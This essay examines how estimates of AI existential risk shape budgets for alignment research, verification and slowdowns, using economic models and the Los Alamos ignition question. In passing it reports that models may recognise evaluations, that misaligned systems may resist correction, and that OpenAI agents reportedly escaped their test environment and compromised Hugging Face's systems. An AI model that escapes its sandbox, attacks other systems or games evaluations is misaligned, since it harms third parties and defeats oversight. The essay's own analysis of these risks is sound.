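# How beliefs about the stakes of advanced AI affect spending on alignment research and verification

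## From a belief about risk to money, staff and caution

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). People who accept that the danger is real still disagree about its size. Many give a personal estimate of the probability, known as p(doom), and campaigners, companies and officials use such estimates to argue for more or less money, staff and restraint. In these arguments, the stakes combine how bad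 the outcome could be with how likely people think it is. What someone will pay for depends on several further judgements as well as their view of the stakes.

People who expect a catastrophe base their concern on what more capable AI systems could do. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. A system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might behave well in training but differently once it has the power to resist correction. Societies may also come to depend on AI so heavily that people can no longer take decisions back from it. Competition makes all of these dangers worse by pushing developers to release systems before testing them properly. Other experts doubt this premise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and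 P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster expect AI to remain a controllable tool that people can switch off, while those in the other expect it to be an agent that develops drives towards self-preservation and control. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a similar spread of views on loss of control, which some experts call implausible.

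Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Anthropic, for example, trains its models with a written "constitution", a set of values and principles that accompanies every training task (SiliconANGLE, 2026, reporting on an essay by Amodei). Verification is checking, by calculation, testing or outside inspection, that a system or an experiment is safe enough to go ahead. Before releasing a model, a company might let an outside team measure how much it helps someone plan a cyberattack, and hold it back if the help is substantial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for showing that a system meets its specification. It also describes a growing obstacle to such tests, which is that some models now show signs of recognising when they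 are being evaluated, and this weakens trust in the results. Verifying an agreement is a separate activity, which means checking that the parties keep it.

### Expected value

The usual way to compare unlikely harms is to multiply the size of each by its probability, which gives its expected value. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten lives (0.01 × 1,000). Halving that chance to 0.5 per cent saves five lives in expectation, while reducing it only to 0.9 per cent saves one. In general, the benefit of a measure is (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ is the probability of the harm without the measure, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

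The "saving" is an average over many similar situations. In 99 cases out of 100, nobody would have died anyway, and an observer looking back sees only the cost. The method is even harder to apply to existential risk, because L is so large that even a minute p₀ can dominate the sum, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate p₀. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and then install better safeguards.

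### Five questions between a belief and a budget

An estimate of p(doom) gives only p₀, the probability of harm. Anyone who wants to turn it into a budget also has to work out how bad the harm would be, how far spending would lower the risk, who would bear the cost, and what rivals would do in the meantime.

The probability a person gives for a disaster depends on how severe a harm must be to count. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for harms that rule recovery out. A person who counts both will report a higher probability than one who counts only the second, even if they expect the same future. The time span matters as much, since a 10 per cent chance within a decade is more urgent than the same chance within a century.

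How much a given sum lowers the risk depends on whether there is useful work to fund. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even low estimates of the risk justify large spending, but its calculation assumes the money removes the danger entirely, which no real programme can guarantee. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a smaller return. The AI company in the model starts by giving half of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to research on stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. It then shifts compute from customers to safety, moving more in the early months. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the final period of development, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. For someone who starts with an estimate of 25 per cent, the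 same shift lowers it to 14 per cent.

The spending therefore buys a cut of 24 percentage points in one case and 11 in the other, so its effect depends on the initial belief. Both figures assume a level of productivity for safety research that Gan fitted to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research produced no knowledge, the cut would be zero in both cases.

Sceptics can also accept that some risk exists and still see little reason to fund work on it directly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one argument that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, that societies have good reason to reduce that frailty anyway, and that there is therefore little need for significant resources aimed at AI takeover in particular. The paper lists the last step as open to debate, and it is the doubtful one, because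 measures worth having for other reasons may leave much of the danger in place.

Who bears the burden of safety research can depend on how a company raises the money or compute. In Gan's model, the company can take resources from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which delays stronger models. Taking them from customers sacrifices less if the company can give customers most of its compute once development is complete; if it cannot, capability research should contribute too. The harm from AI, however, falls on everyone. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls the resulting gap the hazard externality: each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Suppose three firms would share a loss equally and one of them pays for a measure that saves five lives. That firm counts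 fewer than two of the five as its own gain, so it may decline a measure that is well worth its price to the three together.

Competition can weaken the effect of one company's caution. Gan modelled three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they compete, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute they put into capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly and the industry gets part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

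People inside the industry describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, signed a letter saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His claim is about China's behaviour and is consistent with either a high or a low estimate of the risk.

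### The same estimate, opposite demands

Two officials who both put p(doom) at 10 per cent can still disagree about funding alignment research or pausing AI development. Suppose the first thinks a billion dollars of alignment research would lower the risk to 6 per cent, while the second thinks it would stay at 10 because nobody yet knows which experiments to run. The first will ask for the money and the second will vote against it. They could also agree about research but disagree about how rivals would respond to a pause. If one expects other countries to join, cutting the risk to 5 per cent, and the other expects a less careful developer to take the lead, raising it to 12, they will campaign on opposite sides of a bill to impose a pause.

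In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger, who stayed, thought Anthropic was "trying its best", though he conceded that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Coxon objected to the race. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help to justify pushing ahead. Axios reported a number only for Hubinger, so the two may have held different estimates of the risk, but their public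 disagreement was about what a careful company can achieve while others are racing.

### Research, checking or delay

Someone who thinks the risk is high can ask for more research, more checking before developers continue, or a slower pace of development. People often make these demands together, but meeting them requires different people to do different things.

One response to the risk is to fund more research, which aims to make AI safer without changing the pace of development. Casper and colleagues ask for faster growth in public and private funding because, they argue, investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. A second response is more checking, so that the next step in development depends on evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could confirm whether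 the company keeps to its safety practices. A third response is to slow development even where no test has failed. The Future of Life Institute took this position furthest in a 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. Coxon has said that a temporary ban on improving model capabilities may eventually be necessary, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. The employees' letter of July 2026 was milder than either, since it asked the US government to help develop the tools for a future slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

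A single company can pay for research or admit inspectors without waiting for its competitors, but it may lose its position if it slows down alone. This is why people who want a slower pace so often address governments. Safety spending and slowing down can also differ widely in their effects. In Gan's racing model, requiring every company to put a quarter of its compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, a far smaller reduction than the common rule on pace achieves. Part of the pace rule's advantage comes from the model's assumption that half of the baseline growth in safety knowledge comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. Waiting would help less if safety knowledge did not grow by itself.

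Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks current models offer a great deal to study, so a year or two of delay would now be useful. This is a change in his view of how much a delay would achieve. But he also cited faster progress and a recent security incident at OpenAI, so his estimate of the danger may have risen too, and his essay does not show how much each change influenced his position.

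### Inferring cause from belief

Organisations full of worried people tend to spend more on safety, but this does not show that worry causes the spending. Field's survey illustrates the problem. Respondents rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Worry may have led the safety researchers to their jobs, or they may equally have learned to worry on the job. Shared training may also explain both, since only ten safety researchers answered and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. About a tenth of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied, so respondents in the other groups may be self-selected too.

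Beliefs about risk also affect where people choose to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A large safety staff there reflects who applied as well as what management believes. Departures also change who is on the staff. Axios reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes his stated belief more credible, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

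Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps all companies in their current positions, so it could call for a slowdown out of either sincere alarm or self-interest. The call is therefore weak evidence that the company believes the risk is serious, though its alarm may still be sincere.

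Four kinds of evidence can help to show whether a belief influenced a decision, at a wartime laboratory or at an AI company: dated statements of belief, budgets, headcounts, and decisions to stop or proceed. Dates matter because a belief first voiced after money was allocated cannot easily explain the allocation. Budgets are useful only alongside details of what the money bought, since safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, as Gan notes, and some work serves both. Headcounts show whether promised staff were hired. Decisions to stop are the strongest evidence because they require giving up the most, but even they can have a more immediate cause than belief. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks later its chief scientist,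 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. The order of events suggests that the incident was the immediate cause of the pause, though people at OpenAI who already shared Pachocki's view may have been more ready to act on it.

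## An economist's estimate of what a given risk would justify spending

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans faced a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent and gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) by going out, travelling and working less. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from this sacrifice. Many experts believe the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. He then uses a model to estimate what people who accepted a given probability of catastrophe would spend if they valued their own lives as US government agencies do. The later cases, in which people with stated beliefs chose actual sums, can be compared with his estimates.

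Jones relies little on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that, with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent, society would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The two dangers also differ in who gains from caution. Staying at home in 2020 lowered a person's own risk that week, whereas paying for alignment research protects everybody, including people who pay nothing.

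### The price of a small risk

Officials deciding whether to pay for a safer road junction need a price for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of estimating it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, which is the usual method in Europe, or infer it from people's choices. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

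Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year, without accounting for how well the spending works.

This step goes well beyond the evidence, because the wage studies concern risks of around 1 in 10,000 and a 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger. If the price stayed in proportion, avoiding a 10 per cent risk would be worth $1 million a head, or nearly 12 years of GDP per person, which hardly anyone could pay. Jones's full model deals with this by making each further sacrifice of income more painful than the last. It still treats every percentage point of survival as equally valuable, though some people might accept a 1 per cent risk that others would find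 intolerable. The usual figure may also be too low for this purpose. Shulman and Thornley think preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague should be valued more highly than preventing accidental deaths, because these are worse ways to die. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer deaths for the same reason.

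### Consumption against survival

The model has one person who stands for the whole of society. Over a period of T years this person divides their income, y, between consumption, c, and mitigation spending, x. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or does not, and if it does not, the person enjoys the rest of their life. They choose x to make the following sum as large as possible:

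u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consuming, δ(x) is the probability of extinction once they have spent x, V is the value of the life that follows, and β is a discount for its coming later. Jones gives the probability this form:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people paying, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Because the function is exponential, each additional billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so the first billion reduces the risk more than the tenth.

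Because α is not intuitive, Jones derives it from ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate. His baseline for ξ is one half, so spending a tenth of GDP every year for ten years would halve the removable risk.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
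| φ | share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| V | value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| θ | how fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |
| β | discount on the future | 0.99 per year | fixed |
| W_F | weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

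The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by average US consumption of about $56,000 a year. It applies to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. The danger arrives after ten years, when 30 would remain, so Jones scales the figure down to 135, and discounting reduces it further to about 122.

The person should go on spending until the last dollar buys as much in extra survival as it would have bought in consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition, and here it reads:

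u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life at stake. With the baseline numbers and s as the share of GDP that goes to mitigation, the condition reduces to roughly

exp(6.93s) = 4.23 × (δ₀ / 1%) × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 comes from ξ and T, and the 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122. As s grows, the left side rises because the cheap reductions in risk run out, and the right side falls because people have less left to live on. At a risk of 1 per cent, the two sides are equal when s is 15.8 per cent. Spending at that level costs about $13,400 per person a year for a decade and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

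### How spending responds to belief

Jones reports the justified spending for three levels of risk. Solving the same equation for other levels shows how a change in p(doom) would change the budget of someone who accepted the rest of the model.

| Risk with no spending | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | calculated from the model |
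| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | Jones |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% | Jones |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | Jones |
| 5% | 32.6% | 2.8% | calculated from the model |
| 10% | 39.5% | 5.3% | calculated from the model |

Below a risk of about 0.24 per cent, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar's worth of benefit. Just above that point the budget rises steeply, to 1 per cent of GDP at a risk of 0.26 per cent and more than 8 per cent of GDP at a risk of 0.5 per cent. It rises more slowly after that. Doubling the estimated risk from 5 to 10 per cent adds only seven percentage points to a budget of a third of GDP.

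In this model, people with a p(doom) of 5 per cent and people with one of 10 per cent would both want to spend vastly more than anyone does now. Although these sound like rival positions in public argument, the difference between them doesn't affect whether to raise spending from its present level, whereas the difference between either of them and a tenth of a per cent does.

Jones's simulations also rarely produce a small budget. He drew 10 million random combinations of parameters from the ranges in the first table and found the best budget for each. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP. The best budget was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent, and in between in fewer than one run in fifty. When he let the risk range up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8 per cent.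 These frequencies depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they show how the answer varies with the assumptions, not how likely mitigation is to be worthwhile.

The threshold is sharp partly because of the shape of the risk function, in which the first dollar reduces risk only slightly more than the second. If a few outstanding research projects lacked funding, even a person who put the risk at 0.1 per cent would want to fund only those. A low estimate would then justify a small budget, whereas in the model it justifies no spending.

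### The assumption that carries the result

Jones also offers a rough version of the calculation, which separates the three things that matter:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 per cent more. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. With a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. The full model gives nearly nine times as much because effectiveness works out much higher, at 0.275. The other two factors, the value of life and the risk that remains after spending, are both lower.

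That number assumes that ξ, the extent to which spending a year's GDP would reduce the danger from AI, is one half. Nobody has measured ξ, and Jones tries values from 0 to 0.99. If ξ is 0.2, the best budget falls to 7.2 per cent of GDP. If ξ is 0.8, the budget also falls, to 12.5 per cent, because less spending is needed to reduce the risk. His equation implies that at a risk of 1 per cent, spending is not worthwhile if ξ is below about 0.15.

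Someone who thinks the risk is high should therefore still spend nothing if they expect research to do too little to reduce it. In Jones's model, this applies to a person who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent but thinks that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a hundredth of the part that can be removed. A person who puts the risk at 1 per cent but accepts the model's baseline assumption about how effective research is should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP. In January 2025 Jones wrote in the abstract that it "is optimal" to invest at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most scenarios, but by March he had softened this to say that such spending "can be justified".

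The function also doesn't allow for spending that increases the risk. In a discussion of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. If some safety work helps developers build stronger systems sooner, the average dollar reduces risk less than a dollar spent on the good projects.

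A smaller weakness is that Jones measures the value of life against consumption per person but then treats consumption and GDP as the same thing. The $10 million value of a life equals about 118 years of GDP per person, compared with 180 years of consumption per person, and using GDP throughout lowers the baseline budget to about 11 per cent. The conclusion that people should spend a great deal still holds.

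It is harder to see where the money would go. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, and $280 billion would have been $700 million for each of them. The field has grown since, and money can buy computing power as well as staff. But new researchers take years to train, and a budget that grew a thousandfold in one year would mostly raise the pay of people already in the field. The model has no such limit, because a dollar spent in its first year does as much good as a dollar spent in its tenth.

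### Two other routes to a large budget

Growiec and Prettner estimate the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk of extinction from AI. In their model, a planner acting for all humanity compares rapid AI-driven growth that carries some risk with the same growth made safe by giving up a fixed fraction of consumption every year, for ever. If there were a 1 per cent chance of extinction when AI takes over and a further 1 per cent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption to remove both risks. With the discount and growth rates that Growiec and Prettner prefer (3 and 30 per cent a year), the figure is about 25 per cent. To remove an immediate risk of 10 per cent, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption.

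These sums are upper limits because they assume the spending removes the risk completely. Jones's budgets are lower at the same level of risk, largely because the spender in his model chooses how much imperfect protection to buy. At a total risk of about 2 per cent, though, both Jones's baseline and Growiec and Prettner's model justify giving up at least a tenth of income or consumption every year. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero per cent of world GDP.

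Shulman and Thornley start from a proposed programme of projects that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by a tenth of a percentage point. For the size of the risks, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

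The rest of the calculation follows ordinary government accounting. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happened, so the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came ten years later and were discounted at 7 per cent a year, it would be worth $646 billion, well above the programme's cost. With less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley find benefits more than 20 times the cost.

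Most of that money would go on defences against pandemics. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the total, or about $1 billion a year, while 15.8 per cent of US GDP is more than $4 trillion a year. The figures differ so much because Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of projects is worth funding, while Jones asks how much people should spend if useful projects never run out. Shulman and Thornley value a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of global catastrophe at $646 billion, so the $10 billion is justified if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 65,000. That claim is far easier to accept than a value for ξ, but it also rests on judgement, because they do not estimate each project's share of the expected benefit.

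### When several countries have to pay

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier accepts the main conclusion of Jones's paper but points out that it does not specify who would do the spending. A real government counts only part of the benefit as its own, like the companies in Gan's account of the hazard externality.

Jones's equation can show how much it matters whether countries decide together. Suppose three equal countries face the baseline risk of 1 per cent, and each counts only its own citizens' lives. Each spends 15.8 per cent of GDP if they decide together, but only 3.8 per cent if each decides separately, taking the others' budgets as given. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, but a country deciding separately spends less because two-thirds of the benefit of its last dollar goes abroad. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about a $1 trillion project that would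 reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a coalition that splits the cost.

Jones also models a single decision-maker with no rivals to race against, so his budgets estimate what humanity should want to spend and can't be used to predict what any company would spend. He notes that AI labs' decisions have huge effects on others and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

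### Waiting instead of paying

The 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up in the pandemic was mostly activity that did not take place. The closest equivalent for AI would be to use it later or not at all. Jones leaves out this option by assuming that AI will be developed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study when to adopt it.

In their model, an economy of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the starting probability is 20 per cent, and the average wait is 20 years if a disaster is coming, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should therefore wait until its gain from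 switching exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back, which means that the sectors that could do the least harm should switch first.

With these numbers, and with half of the sectors unable to return to the old technology, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it, and because high growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. Private companies would move faster, since they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes on use, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

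At any given moment, the calculation multiplies the probability of a disaster by the chance of being unable to turn back, so halving either one has the same effect. Someone with a high p(doom) who trusts that people could always switch AI off may therefore want no more delay than someone with a low p(doom) who thinks each step is permanent.

The case for waiting depends on learning that happens whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the conclusion tends to reverse if regulators discover harms by watching AI in use. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Regulators can realistically learn this way about harms such as disinformation or poor teaching in schools, but for extinction the first clear evidence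 could come too late. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also fits extinction imperfectly, because it describes damage in sectors that use AI, not danger from the most capable system in a laboratory.

Whether to go ahead at all depends on how much extra wealth is worth, a judgement that has little to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction that their planner would accept in return for growth of 30 per cent a year. The answer depends on θ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 per cent. If θ is 1, so that welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, the planner accepts up to 45 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on p(doom), the growth AI would bring and the discount rate, and still reach opposite decisions because one of them thinks great wealth matters more.

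### Counting people who do not yet exist

Jones's budgets so far ignore future generations. Adding one generation, equal in number to the people now alive, raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Some philosophers argue that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and outweighs causes such as fighting poverty, because humanity could survive for millions of years. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government acting on this view would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this.

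In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic behind the astronomical claim. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this is only four centuries' worth, because humanity is unlikely to last long. At 0.1 per cent, it is nearly a thousand centuries' worth.

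Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected centuries after it, so the cut is worth f × v, whatever the value of r. Halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are therefore both worth half a century of human life. If people instead cut the risk by a fixed amount, say a tenth of a percentage point, the cut is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20 per cent as at 0.2 per cent. These values rise if each century is better than the last, but even if value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth less than five times the present century.

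According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad concludes that people who want more work on existential risk should stop trying to convince others that the risk is already high. In Jones's table, by contrast, a higher risk always justifies more spending once it has passed the threshold. The results differ because Jones assumes a danger that comes once, while Thorstad assumes one that returns every century and reduces the value of the future survivors can expect. A risk of 20 per cent per century would reduce the expected value of 30 remaining years of life by only about 3 per cent, so Thorstad's argument barely changes the cost-benefit case for people alive today. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that many measures against global catastrophes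 pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but deny that preventing extinction deserves special priority in standard models of population.

Thorstad identifies the best reply to his argument, which is that humanity is in a "time of perils": the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. He thinks the evidence for this is weak. His critics answer that it need not be strong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.1 per cent per century after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. In Thorstad's own model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about two centuries of human life, roughly twenty times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident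 to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

The reply works only for people who think the safer future has a real chance of happening. A campaigner who raises the public's estimate of p(doom) strengthens the case for spending on behalf of people now alive, but to make the case for spending on behalf of distant generations, the campaigner must also persuade the public that the danger will pass.

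## Physicists and experiments that might end the world: Los Alamos and the colliders

Jones could assume a probability of catastrophe and work out how much spending it would justify, but anyone deciding about a real project has to estimate the probability first. Twice in the twentieth century, physicists tried to calculate whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb, some physicists feared that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In 1999, the worry was that a new particle collider near New York would create a form of matter that consumed the planet. Both projects went ahead. The physicists reasoned carefully about whether these disasters could happen, but much less carefully about how much risk would be acceptable.

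### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse, forming other nuclei and releasing energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that the idea "caused great excitement".

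Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite, according to Compton's memoir, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) summarise in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Bethe meanwhile examined the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

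Nobody stopped work while the question was open. Philip Ball says in Nautilus that Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and felt they had to continue while they tried to quantify the danger. (Ball dates their meeting to 1943, but Bethe remembered it as 1942.) Concern about that danger led a few theorists to spend some weeks or months studying it, and it did not delay the bomb.

### Energy in and energy out

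At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a fuller calculation. In August 1946, a year after the first test, they and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in report LA-602, which stayed secret until the 1970s.

A fusion reaction in the air can spread only if the hot region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from nitrogen fusion and depends on how often nuclei collide, how often a collision leads to fusion and how much energy each fusion releases. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

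Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the output of the most energetic reaction they feared. Even so, the calculated energy losses were thousands of times greater than the gains at lower temperatures. This ratio, the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

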